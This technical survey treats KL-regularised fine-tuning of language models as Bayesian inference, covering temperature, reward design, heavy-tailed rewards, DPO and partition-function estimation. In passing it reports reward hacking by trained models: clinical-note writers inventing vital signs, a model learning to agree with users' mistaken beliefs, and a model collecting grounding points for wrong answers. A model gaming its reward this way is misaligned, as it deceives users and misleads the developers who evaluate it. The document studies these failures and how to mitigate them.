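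Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to set the weight on the loss, which here is 1/β. One is to choose how far a given piece of information should shift the odds between two hypotheses. For a policy, a developer might decide that one extra point of reward should triple a response's odds, which means β = 1/ln 3, or 0.91. If it should multiply them by ten, β is 0.43. Another method is to make the expected loss from the data, before any arrive, equal to the expected loss from the prior. The prior loss is the amount by which the log prior falls below its peak. In the three-response example, the average shortfall under the reference is 1.65 in reward and 0.389 in log prior. The ratio gives β ≈ 4.2, and the resulting policy still answers A 64% of the time.

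They also suggest treating the weight as one more unknown with its own prior, or tuning it until the posterior's intervals match conventional confidence intervals, but they don't recommend one method over the others. It's hard to see how matching intervals would work for a policy, which isn't an estimate of anything. McAlinn and Takanashi consider the weight part of the decision maker's preferences and therefore think it needs an explicit justification. Korbak and colleagues admit that their Bayesian perspective offers limited guidance on such settings. Generalised Bayes thus removes the need for a fictitious observation, but β must still be chosen.

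### Planning as if lucky

Control as inference is a flawed way to plan when the environment is random. It conditions on success, so it infers what probably happened given that things went well. That often includes good luck, which a planner can't count on.

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe option with reward 0 and a gamble on a fair coin, with reward 2 for heads and −4 for tails. The gamble's expected reward is −1. The reference policy picks each option with probability 1/2, and β = 1.

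Conditioning on success values the gamble by averaging the exponentials of the two outcomes and taking the logarithm:

log(0.5 e² + 0.5 e⁻⁴) = log 3.704 = 1.309

The bad outcome contributes almost nothing to this average, so the gamble looks better than playing safe. The posterior probability of gambling is 3.704/(1 + 3.704), or 0.787. The inference is correct, because most of the successful runs were gambles. But the coin landed heads in 99.8% of the successful gambles, and the next toss still has only a 50% chance of heads.

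Levine explains the error as an assumption that the agent can influence the environment, subject to a penalty. Here it is as if the agent could load the coin to land heads 99.8% of the time, with a penalty of 0.676 nats, the KL divergence between the loaded coin and the fair one. The gamble's average payoff with the loaded coin is 1.985, and subtracting the penalty leaves 1.309.

He fixes this by requiring the environment to follow its true probabilities, so that only the policy can change. Under that constraint, he still looks for the distribution over trajectories closest to the posterior. The gamble is then worth its true average, −1, and the probability of gambling is e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.269.

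| | Reference | Conditioning on success | Environment held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value given to the gamble | – | 1.309 | −1 |
| Probability of gambling | 0.5 | 0.787 | 0.269 |
| Average reward with a fair coin | −0.500 | −0.787 | −0.269 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | 0.176 | 0.111 |
| Objective J | −0.500 | −0.963 | −0.380 |

The policy that conditions on success does worse than no training. The repaired policy is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, but it is no longer an exact posterior. The log evidence in this problem is 0.855, and the best bound any policy can reach is −0.380. No policy can close this gap of 1.235, because that would require controlling the coin. Levine finds the repair a bit unsatisfying for this reason, though it is still variational inference with a restricted approximating family.

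A modified form of the earlier loss formula still holds. Liu (2026) proves in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* that a policy's loss equals β times the KL divergence between its trajectories and those of the optimal policy, when both act in the real environment. In the gamble, the policy that conditions on success loses 0.583, which equals its KL divergence from the repaired policy.

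A model that writes a single response to a prompt avoids the problem, since adding a chosen token to a text has only one possible result. Agents that use tools or websites may still face it. Hwang and colleagues treat the environment's behaviour as part of the policy, so their target is the posterior that includes luck. That can be reasonable in their setting, because they run 15 simulated attempts in parallel, drop unpromising ones along the way and score the best at the end. A lucky attempt that they can keep is a real success. An agent spending someone's money on a live website can't discard its unlucky attempts in this way.

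### Uncertainty about the environment

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) considers agents that must learn about their environment by acting in it. It objects that control as inference ignores the agent's uncertainty about the environment, so its "posterior" probability that an action is optimal generally has little to do with how likely that action is to be the best one, given what the agent has seen.

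Their counterexample has N actions, which the agent can try repeatedly. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers the two cases equally likely. All the other actions give slightly less than 1 (0.999 in their experiment). The best plan over a long run is to try action 2 once, then stick with it if the reward is 2 or switch permanently to action 1 if the reward is −2. Compared with an agent that knew the rewards from the start, this plan loses nothing in the first case and 3 points in the second, so it loses 1.5 points on average.

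Control as inference weights each action by the exponential of its expected reward divided by β. Action 2 has an expected reward of 0, the lowest of any action. With 100 actions, the agent tries it about once in 270 attempts at β = 1 and about once in 2.2 million at β = 0.1. O'Donoghue and colleagues find that the average loss grows in proportion to N even at the best temperature.

They discuss two alternatives. In Thompson sampling (1933), the agent draws one possible environment at random according to its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best there. It tries action 2 with probability one half each time until it learns which environment it is in, and loses 2 points on average. K-learning, which O'Donoghue introduced in 2018, is closer to control as inference, but takes the exponential before averaging over the agent's beliefs. The weight on action 2 becomes (e^(2/β) + e^(−2/β))/2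 instead of e⁰. With 100 actions and β = 0.1, the agent tries action 2 first with probability 0.99. The average loss in their experiment was at most 2.2 points. In larger problems, K-learning approximates this calculation by adding a bonus to each action's estimated reward. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often.

Averaging exponentials also made the planner in the gamble too optimistic. Optimism helps here because trying action 2 once reveals its value for every later attempt. It doesn't help with a fair coin, because past tosses give no information about future ones.

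O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that algorithms based on control as inference can work extremely well where exploration isn't the main difficulty. Their objection doesn't affect Korbak and colleagues' algebra, since π* is the optimum for a given reward function, whatever anyone believes about that function. But the objection does count against reading π* as a summary of what is known about good responses. A reward model usually supplies one number per response, without a measure of uncertainty, so two responses with the same score get the same tilt even if one score is based on thousands of similar comparisons and the other is a guess. K-learning's optimism would be a poor remedy in the standard pipeline, because the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, and trying a response whose score is uncertain produces no new information about whether people would like it.

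## What must a reward function specify if it is to act as a log-likelihood?

To act as a log-likelihood, a reward function must specify the sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as their order, even among responses that are far from the best. This is because the tilted distribution makes each response's probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β), so every gap affects the relative probability of two responses. If training only maximised the average reward, the reward function would only have to give the right response the highest reward.

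In the three-response example, the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Squaring the rewards gives 0, 1 and 4, which rank the responses in the same order, but at β = 1 C becomes about three times as likely under the tilted distribution.

| Change to the reward | Rewards of A, B, C | Optimal policy at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2 | 0.400, 0.389, 0.211 |
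| Add 5 | 5, 6, 7 | 0.400, 0.389, 0.211 |
| Double | 0, 2, 4 | 0.133, 0.350, 0.517 |
| Square | 0, 1, 4 | 0.170, 0.165, 0.664 |

Under the original rewards, the policy in the last row loses 0.474 relative to the optimum. The untrained reference loses only 0.209.

Adding 5 changes nothing, because Z absorbs it. Kang notes that the same is true of any prompt-only shift, meaning an amount f(x) that is the same for every response to a prompt. At a fixed β, no other change is harmless. If two rewards r and r′ give the same tilted distribution, then dividing one formula by the other and taking logarithms gives

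r′(x,y) − r(x,y) = β log [Z′(x)/Z(x)]

and the right side doesn't depend on the response.

The reward's scale matters only through r/β, so a developer can correct for it by adjusting β if the scale is the same on every prompt. If a reward model's scores are spread twice as widely on medical questions as on cooking questions, the effective temperature is half as high for the medical questions.

So to act as a log-likelihood, a reward has to get the differences between responses right, in units of β. A gap of one point at β = 0.1 multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000, whether or not anyone meant it to. (How far comparisons can supply these magnitudes is a separate question.)

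### Adding rewards

Developers often want several things from a response and add up a reward for each. Since

exp((r₁ + r₂)/β) = exp(r₁/β) × exp(r₂/β)

adding rewards multiplies likelihoods. *Mix and Match* (2022) uses this to control the style of generated text with several off-the-shelf scorers. It treats each score as an energy, which is a negative log-probability without its normalising constant, and adds the energies.

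Bayes' rule allows this multiplication when the pieces of evidence are independent given the response. When they aren't, the sum counts some evidence twice. In the extreme case, adding the scores of two identical copies of a reward model gives the doubled reward in the table, and the probability of C rises from 0.211 to 0.517 without any new information.

Partial overlap has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose two judges always agree, and they approve of one response 90% of the time and of another 50% of the time. Both judges are 1.8 times as likely to approve of the first response as of the second. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives 0.81 and 0.25, a ratio of 3.24. Averaging the two log-probabilities would give the correct ratio here, but it would underweight two judges who were independent.

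A sum also lets a high score on one property offset a low score on another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report on training a tool-using model, describes a reward that added points for correctness to points for grounding the answer in the tools' output, so the model could earn the grounding points even when its answer was wrong.

### A reward that is the log-probability of something

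Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from an event and work back to the reward. They call a response good if a person would prefer it to some benchmark response to the same prompt. Their target is the reference policy conditioned on the response being good, so the right reward at β = 1 is the log-probability of this event. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is

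u(x,y) = log σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y_b))

where r is the learned reward, y_b is the benchmark response and u is the transformed reward that the policy trains on. At other temperatures the tilt is the event's probability raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.5, for example, this is the probability that two independent judges would both prefer the response to the benchmark.

Anyone can check whether people prefer a response to the benchmark, which makes this preference an improvement on the optimality variable O of control as inference. The transformed reward u is never above zero, so exp(u) is a proper probability and Z can't exceed 1. The benchmark is essential because comparisons determine r only up to a shift that depends on the prompt, and a nonlinear function of r alone would depend on that arbitrary shift.

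The transformed reward u rises almost one for one with r well below the benchmark and flattens out above it. Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat the benchmark 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their raw rewards differ by 2.31, so at β = 1 training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about ten. Training on u multiplies them by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. The smaller factor seems safer because a learned reward model probably can't distinguish such responses reliably.

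The transform also changes what a sum of rewards means. If each property has its own transformed reward, their sum is the log-probability that the response is good on every property. Suppose one response beats the benchmark 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The raw rewards add up to log 81 for each, so the tilt favours neither. The transformed rewards add up to log 0.81 for the first and log 0.446 for the second, which favours the more balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

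This requires the judgements to be independent given the prompt and the response. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still be correlated across responses, and usually are. But if some labellers dislike all medical advice and mark the same answer down on both properties, the assumption fails and the sum counts their dislike twice.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on public data about helpfulness and harmlessness, using small reward models and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. For harmlessness the benchmark was a stock refusal, and for helpfulness it was the estimated 85th percentile of the reference policy's rewards on that prompt. The transform compresses the rewards, which partly resembles raising β, so a fair test has to compare policies at equal KL divergence. In that comparison, the transformed reward did better than the raw reward at every level they tried. Policies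 trained on it produced fewer responses with very low or suspiciously high rewards. They also formatted answers as lists and told people to consult a professional less often, both of which the raw reward had encouraged.

When both properties were combined, the transformed sum did better even at low KL, where there is little reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) to prevent. Wang and colleagues attribute that part of the gain to the logical "and". Subtracting the benchmark without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the algebra predicts for a shift that depends only on the prompt, and applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the benchmark made the results worse. The evaluators were models, one of them trained on the same preference data as the reward, so the size of the improvement for real users is less certain.

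Later work supports the general shape of the transform more than the exact formula. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends bounded rewards that rise quickly at first and then level off, and finds that centred versions of several sigmoid-like functions do better than uncentred ones. In its experiments, lowering the reward ceiling had much the same effect as raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) applies the economic idea that gains matter most to someone who has little. It transforms each reward before summing so that several good scores can't make up for one unacceptable score.

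*SAIL-RL* (2025), which trains models that handle images as well as text, multiplies its component rewards instead of averaging them. This differs from multiplying likelihoods, which corresponds to adding rewards. With two pass-or-fail rewards and β = 0.2, a response that passes one test and fails the other gets a weight of e⁵, or about 148, if the rewards are added, and a weight of 1 if they are multiplied.

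### Binary rewards and hard constraints

Many recent systems use a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, for instance when a program checks a mathematical answer. The tilt then multiplies the probability of every successful response by the same factor, e^(1/β), before normalising. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives simple formulas for this case. If the reference succeeds with probability p, the tilted policy's success rate is

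μ = p e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p e^(1/β))

and the temperature that gives a chosen success rate follows from

1/β = log [μ/(1 − μ)] − log [p/(1 − p)]

| Reference's success rate | β for 90% success | KL at 90% success (nats) | KL as success approaches 100% (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 90% | infinite | 0 | 0.11 |

The same β therefore gives quite different success rates on easy and hard prompts. Dymetman suggests that developers choose a target success rate and calculate β from it, which requires an estimate of p.

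All successes tie for the highest reward, so as β approaches zero the tilted policy tends to the reference policy conditioned on success, which gives each success probability π_ref(y)/p and every other response probability zero. The Bayesian reading is most literal in this limit, because the event is "this response succeeds" and its likelihood is 1 or 0.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) reaches the same distribution by setting the reward to the log-probability of positive feedback, with β = 1. If correct responses always receive positive feedback and incorrect ones never do, the reward for a failure is log 0, or minus infinity, and the optimal policy gives failures zero probability. A 0-or-1 reward leaves some probability of failure at any positive β. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, for example, the tilted policy fails about 0.04% of the time.

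Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Their target is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) b(y) / Z

where b(y) is 1 if y contains no curse words and 0 if it contains any. (Their printed definition has the two values the wrong way round, though their next sentence makes the intended meaning clear.) If 2% of the reference's outputs contain curses, Z is 0.98, every clean text becomes 1.02 times as likely, and the change costs only 0.02 nats.

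They took this kind of filter from *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), which applied it to required words, topics and sentiment. The paper also tested ordinary reinforcement learning with π_ref(y) b(y) itself as the reward. The aim was to sample from the whole distribution, but maximising a density favours its highest points, so the resulting policy peaked on a few sequences.

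Even with the right objective, a real network may end up far from the conditioned reference. Dymetman shows this with strings of three tokens from a three-token vocabulary, where a string is valid if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when choosing the last. At β = 0.2, the best policy that training found put 97% of its probability on the three strings that repeat one token, whereas the conditioned reference gives about half its probability to the other six valid strings. At β = 0.1, the best policy found put 97% on a single string.

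The reason is that at small β even a slight advantage in success rate outweighs a large loss of variety. The conditioned reference would have the smallest KL of any policy that always succeeds, but this policy can't represent it. Training also can't minimise KL(π || target) directly, because that divergence is infinite for any policy that can fail. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses other divergences to approximate the filtered target. On a theorem-proving benchmark, its method outperformed all earlier ones on the number of theorems a model proved at least once in many attempts.

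### What an error does to the policy

Suppose training uses a reward r̂ = r + e, where r is the true reward and e is the error. The policy it aims for is

π̂(y) = π*(y) exp(e(y)/β) / E_π*[exp(e/β)]

This is the ideal policy, tilted a second time by the error. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out. Any other error moves probability towards overrated responses, and the shift is larger when β is small. Overrating a response by half a point multiplies its odds by 1.65 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.1.

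*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the lost reward that contains this exponential factor, and concludes that the loss grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. That describes the policy's sensitivity well, but the loss itself must level off when true rewards are bounded. If they lie between 0 and 2, no policy can lose more than two points. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same magnification applies to flaws in how a reward model combines the judgements of people who disagree.

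Averaging several reward models helps with some errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number n of independently trained models grows, the policy's expected true reward approaches the value it would have under the models' average reward, at a rate of 1/√n. Independent errors cancel, but shared errors remain, and reward models fine-tuned from the same base model tend to share errors. (Averaging is the right operation here because the models all estimate the same quantity. Adding n of them would divide the effective temperature by n.)

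An average measure of error can also be misleading. Dandapanthula and colleagues, whose example of a judge that overrates rare bad outputs appeared earlier, prove a general bound on the loss in the KL-regularised objective:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ C × Var_ρ(e) / (2β)

Here ρ is the distribution of responses used to check the reward, and Var_ρ(e) is the variance of the error on them. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under π*, π̂ or any tilted policy between them to its probability under ρ. In the earlier example, checking responses from the reference gives a variance of only 0.04, but C is 60 because training makes the bad outputs 60 times as likely. The resulting bound of 5.9 is loose, since the actual loss is 1.02, but it shows why a small error on typical responses doesn't guarantee a small loss.

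Their remedy is envelope sampling, a way to choose which responses experts label. For each response, the method finds the highest probability that any policy trained on a plausible correction of the judge could give that response. It then samples responses in proportion to these maxima, which minimises the worst-case C.

In one experiment, a model wrote clinical notes and an automated judge scored their completeness, with a stronger model standing in for a physician. Labelling eight ordinary notes and revising the judge's instructions didn't prevent reward hacking, and the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. When the eight notes were chosen by envelope sampling instead, the share fell to 1.0%.

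In a second experiment, a judge rewarded agreement with a user's mistaken belief. Optimising against it at β = 0.25 raised a model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After 256 labels on ordinary answers, the error rate remained above 33%, compared with 2.1% after 256 labels from the envelope. The theory assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, which a developer usually can't verify.

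### Heavy tails and an infinite partition function

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a more extreme failure. They split the proxy reward, the one used in training, into true utility plus an error, and ask what happens if the error occasionally takes enormous values. A reward R has a heavy tail under the reference policy if, for every a > 0,

e^(at) P(R > t) → ∞ as t → ∞

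A reward distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Power laws have heavy tails and normal distributions don't.

If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can have an average proxy reward as high as we like while its KL divergence from the reference is as small as we like. The proof is a construction. Pick a high threshold t, make responses with rewards above t occur with probability c/t for some constant c, and leave the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. The average reward rises by at least about c, since the favoured responses each earn more than t. The KL divergence is approximately

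(c/t) log [c / (t P(R > t))]

The logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero.

For example, suppose that P(R > t) = 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, which makes the reference's average reward 1.5. With c = 10, the construction gives:

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | Average proxy reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
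| 10,000 | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

The proxy reward is eleven times the reference's in every row, and a larger c would raise it further. But if true utility lies between 0 and 1, the last policy's average utility is within 0.00001 of the reference's, because the two behave differently only that often. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if true utility has a light tail, its average must approach the reference's as the KL divergence goes to zero, however high the proxy reward is.

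The partition function gives the same warning. For any threshold t, the responses above t contribute at least exp(t/β) P(R > t) to the average of exp(R/β), so

Z ≥ exp(t/β) P(R > t)

Setting a = 1/β in the definition of a heavy tail shows that the right side grows without limit, so Z is infinite at every temperature and there is no tilted distribution. The upper bound on the objective, β log Z, is also infinite, so for any policy that training reaches, another scores higher.

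When Z is infinite, Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both reward and KL than to end at one of the nearly unchanged policies in the table, and true utility might then improve. They worry more about training that holds KL near a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. In that case, they expect average utility to end up close to the reference policy's, though their argument is informal.

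Kwa and colleagues also prove that if tails are light, error and utility are independent, and utility has no upper limit, then average utility grows without limit as β approaches zero. "Light" has to mean lighter than exponential. If P(R > t) = e^(−t), Z is finite only when β is above 1, so the theorem's optimal policy doesn't exist at lower temperatures. A normally distributed reward has a finite Z at every β. Independence is also a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice.

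If response length is limited, Z is finite and the rewards can't strictly have a heavy tail. The result still matters if rewards follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values. If the power law above stopped at 10,000, the optimal policy at β = 1 would almost always produce responses with rewards close to 10,000, because favouring them that strongly adds only a few dozen nats of KL divergence.

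Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger model's rewards were roughly normally distributed. On random tokens, the smaller model's rewards were also roughly normal, while the results for the larger model were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that produced the highest-reward sequence they found 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13 nats, whereas a heavy tail would allow large gains with little divergence. They found no clear sign of the catastrophe, though these models are small by present standards and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

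If the reward has a ceiling r_max, Z can't exceed exp(r_max/β), so it can't be infinite. The log-sigmoid transform has a ceiling of zero. But when large values are real, a ceiling introduces an error. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a stock-trading agent whose reward was clipped would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. A ceiling also doesn't correct errors in the rewards below it. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' example, the judge's scores never exceed 1, yet training on them still makes the policy much worse.

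## What does the partition function do, and what happens when it is cancelled, estimated or approximated?

The partition function Z(x) makes the tilted distribution sum to one, and the soft value β log Z(x) is the highest value of the KL-regularised objective that any policy can reach on prompt x. Z also matters during generation, because sampling from the tilted distribution token by token requires weighting each possible next token according to the rewards of all the continuations that could follow it.

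### Prefix values

For a prefix s (the prompt and the text so far), let Z(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over the complete responses that the reference policy would go on to write. For a finished response, Z is just exp(r/β). In these terms, the next-token rule from control as inference is

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × Z(s,a) / Z(s)

where Z(s,a) is the value after adding the token a. Writing V(s) for the soft value β log Z(s), the ratio equals exp([V(s,a) − V(s)]/β), so each token gets its own small tilt. Multiplying these probabilities along a response cancels every intermediate Z and leaves π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β) / Z(x), which is the tilted distribution.

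Suppose the reference model solves a maths problem 10% of the time, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, and β = 0.1. All its solutions begin with "Let" or "The".

| Prefix | Reference probability | Success rate if the reference continues | Z | Soft value | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | – | 10% | 2,204 | 0.770 | – |
| "Let" | 0.20 | 40% | 8,811 | 0.908 | 0.80 |
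| "The" | 0.80 | 2.5% | 552 | 0.631 | 0.20 |

The optimal policy succeeds more than 99.8% of the time from either start. "Let" still has the higher soft value because the reference already succeeds more often from there, so the KL penalty that the soft value subtracts is smaller.

A generator that used the average reward of the reference's continuations (0.4 and 0.025) instead of the soft values would choose "Let" 91% of the time. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) notes that token-by-token updates of this kind, when multiplied together, generally give a different policy from the tilted distribution. The result also depends on the form of the penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) points out that a KL penalty on the whole response counts the divergence of later tokens against each token, but the token-level penalty common in reasoning training doesn't.

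### Why nobody can add it up

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and computing Z exactly would require a reward for each. Z is an average over the reference policy, so it can be estimated by sampling instead. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) observe in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that Z depends on the responses only through their rewards, so computing it requires only the distribution of rewards under the reference policy.

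How hard the sampling is depends on that distribution. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate p,

Z = 1 − p + p e^(1/β)

and estimating Z amounts to estimating p. Rewards from a learned model are often closer to a normal distribution, which is much worse. If they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then at β = 0.1 most of the average comes from rewards around 10, and a draw from the reference exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ attempts. The true soft value is 5, but an estimate from 1,000 samples would typically be about 2.6. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonably precise estimate of Z would take approximately 10⁴⁰ samples.

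### Cancelling it

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the problem by never needing Z. Rafailov and colleagues take the logarithm of the formula for the tilted distribution and solve it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt. Subtracting the equation for y₂ from the equation for y₁ therefore removes it:

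r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log [π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]

The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference. Putting it into the usual reward-model loss, with the policy being trained in place of π*, gives the DPO loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l:

−log σ(β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

Each comparison requires four log-probabilities, which the two models can compute directly, and the policy generates nothing during training.

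In the earlier three-response example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the optimal policy's log-ratios to the reference are −0.559, 0.441 and 1.441. Each is the reward minus log Z, which is 0.559, so the gaps between them are still exactly 1. (These log-ratios, times β, are the implicit reward; whether a real DPO run recovers the reward behind people's preferences is a separate question.)

The gradient of the loss raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

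Because the partition function is cancelled by comparing two responses, training can learn only from pairs. Even if both responses are better than anything the model now writes, the loss favours one over the other. Matrenok and colleagues note that methods based on differences often lower the probability of both responses, which moves probability towards text that the data don't cover. The loss also can't use a single response with a rating. REBEL, which fits differences in log-ratios to differences in numerical rewards, retains the size of each reward gap but still needs pairs.

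### Different prompts and different conversations

If the two responses answer different prompts, β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂) remains. If the reference answers an easy question correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, the questions' soft values at β = 0.1 are 0.989 and 0.770. Either correct answer earns a reward of 1, but its implicit reward under the optimal policy is 0.011 for the easy question and 0.230 for the hard one. A reader comparing the implicit rewards would wrongly conclude that the answer to the hard question is better.

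The same problem can arise in conversations that start with the same prompt. Suppose that people compare two whole conversations, and the DPO loss adds up the log-ratios of all the model's replies, leaving out the user's words. Let sₜ be the conversation just before the model's reply number t, and let V(sₜ) be the best attainable value of the objective from there. If the user's replies are random, the reward of a conversation under the optimal policy is

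r = β Σₜ log [π*(yₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(yₜ|sₜ)] + V(s₁) + Σₜ≥₂ {V(sₜ) − E[V(sₜ)]}

where each expectation is over what the user might have said at that point. V(s₁) cancels between two conversations with the same opening. The last sum measures how much easier or harder the user's replies made things than expected, and it doesn't cancel if the users replied differently.

For example, the model gives the same first reply in two conversations. One user then asks the easy question above and the other asks the hard one, and the model answers both correctly. Both conversations earn a reward of 1, so people have no preference between them. But under the optimal policy, the implicit rewards of the two conversations (β times their summed log-ratios) differ by 0.22, so the DPO loss implies a 55% probability that people will choose the conversation with the hard question. Training would reduce this difference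 and move the policy away from the optimum.

The extra terms vanish if the user's replies are fully predictable from the conversation so far. They also do no harm if people compare different final replies to the same history. Zhang studies similar noise from tool outputs and proves that in one squared-error loss it only adds a constant, which doesn't affect training. That result doesn't carry over to DPO's logistic loss.

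### Estimating it from the reference

When a program can score each answer, one can estimate the soft value in advance. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, do this in a method called A*-PO. In its first stage, the reference policy writes N responses to each training prompt (eight in the main experiments), and the soft value is estimated from their average exponentiated reward:

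V̂(x) = β log [(1/N) Σᵢ exp(r(x,yᵢ)/β)]

In the second stage, the current policy writes one response per prompt, and training reduces the squared error

(β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − [r(x,y) − V̂(x)])²

If V̂ is exact, the tilted distribution makes this error zero for every response.

The estimate is less reliable on hard prompts. If the reference succeeds 10% of the time, all eight responses fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Every exponentiated reward is then 1, so the estimates of log Z and the soft value are both 0.

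| Successes in eight | Probability | Estimated soft value at β = 0.5 | Estimated soft value at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 3 or more | 4% | at least 0.61 | at least 0.90 |
| True value | – | 0.25 | 0.77 |

At β = 0.1 the estimate is either roughly right or completely wrong. Brantley and colleagues prove that A*-PO can still approach the optimum with a reasonable amount of data if the reference model's success rate on every prompt is above some positive minimum. They argue that reinforcement learning is unlikely to teach a model to solve problems it never solves beforehand. In one test, dropping the prompts on which all eight responses failed cut training time by 28% and slightly improved accuracy.

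Errors in V̂ do less harm in A*-PO because it trains on responses from the current policy. Zhang shows that an error in the normaliser shifts the average gradient by the error times the average gradient of log π(y|x) over the training responses. When those responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of log π(y|x) is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to one. The estimated soft value then acts as a baseline, which affects how noisy the updates are but not their average direction. With responses from an older policy or a fixed dataset, that average generally isn't zero, so an error in the normaliser biases the average update.

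This probably explains why A*-PO works despite using two different values of β. It estimates the soft value with β = 0.5, to make the estimate smoother, but uses β = 0.001 in the regression. At a success rate of 10%, the soft value is 0.25 for β = 0.5 and 0.998 for β = 0.001, so the method subtracts a number far from the soft value of the objective it trains on.

On competition maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with A*-PO did about as well as or better than models trained with PPO and GRPO, in roughly half the time. (GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others. PPO normally trains a second network to predict rewards.)

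| Method | Accuracy on MATH500 | Training time (hours) | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 62.8% | – | – |
| PPO | 74.4% | 20.5 | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 73.2% | 20.2 | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 74.6% | 14.7 | 0.124 |
| A*-PO | 76.2% | 11.0 | 0.078 |

With a smaller model and much longer responses, average accuracy on four competitions was 21.6% for A*-PO, 21.5% for PPO and 21.0% for GRPO. A*-PO took 49 hours, compared with 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO, but PPO solved 55% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 51% for A*-PO. Increasing the number of samples, N, improved the estimates and the trained model, but performance on MATH500 levelled off at about eight samples.

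### Replacing it with the mean reward

The average reward of the sampled responses is a simpler substitute for the soft value. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies this method and reports that the developers of Kimi K1.5 and K2 used it. The method is a form of policy mirror descent, which trains in rounds and uses the policy at the start of each round, πₜ, as the reference. The exact update for a round fits the log-ratio log [π(y|x)/πₜ(y|x)] to r/β − log Z. The Kimi method instead fits it to (r − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the average reward.

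The two targets can be far apart. Zhang gives the exact gap:

β log Z = E_ref[r] + β KL(π_ref || π*)

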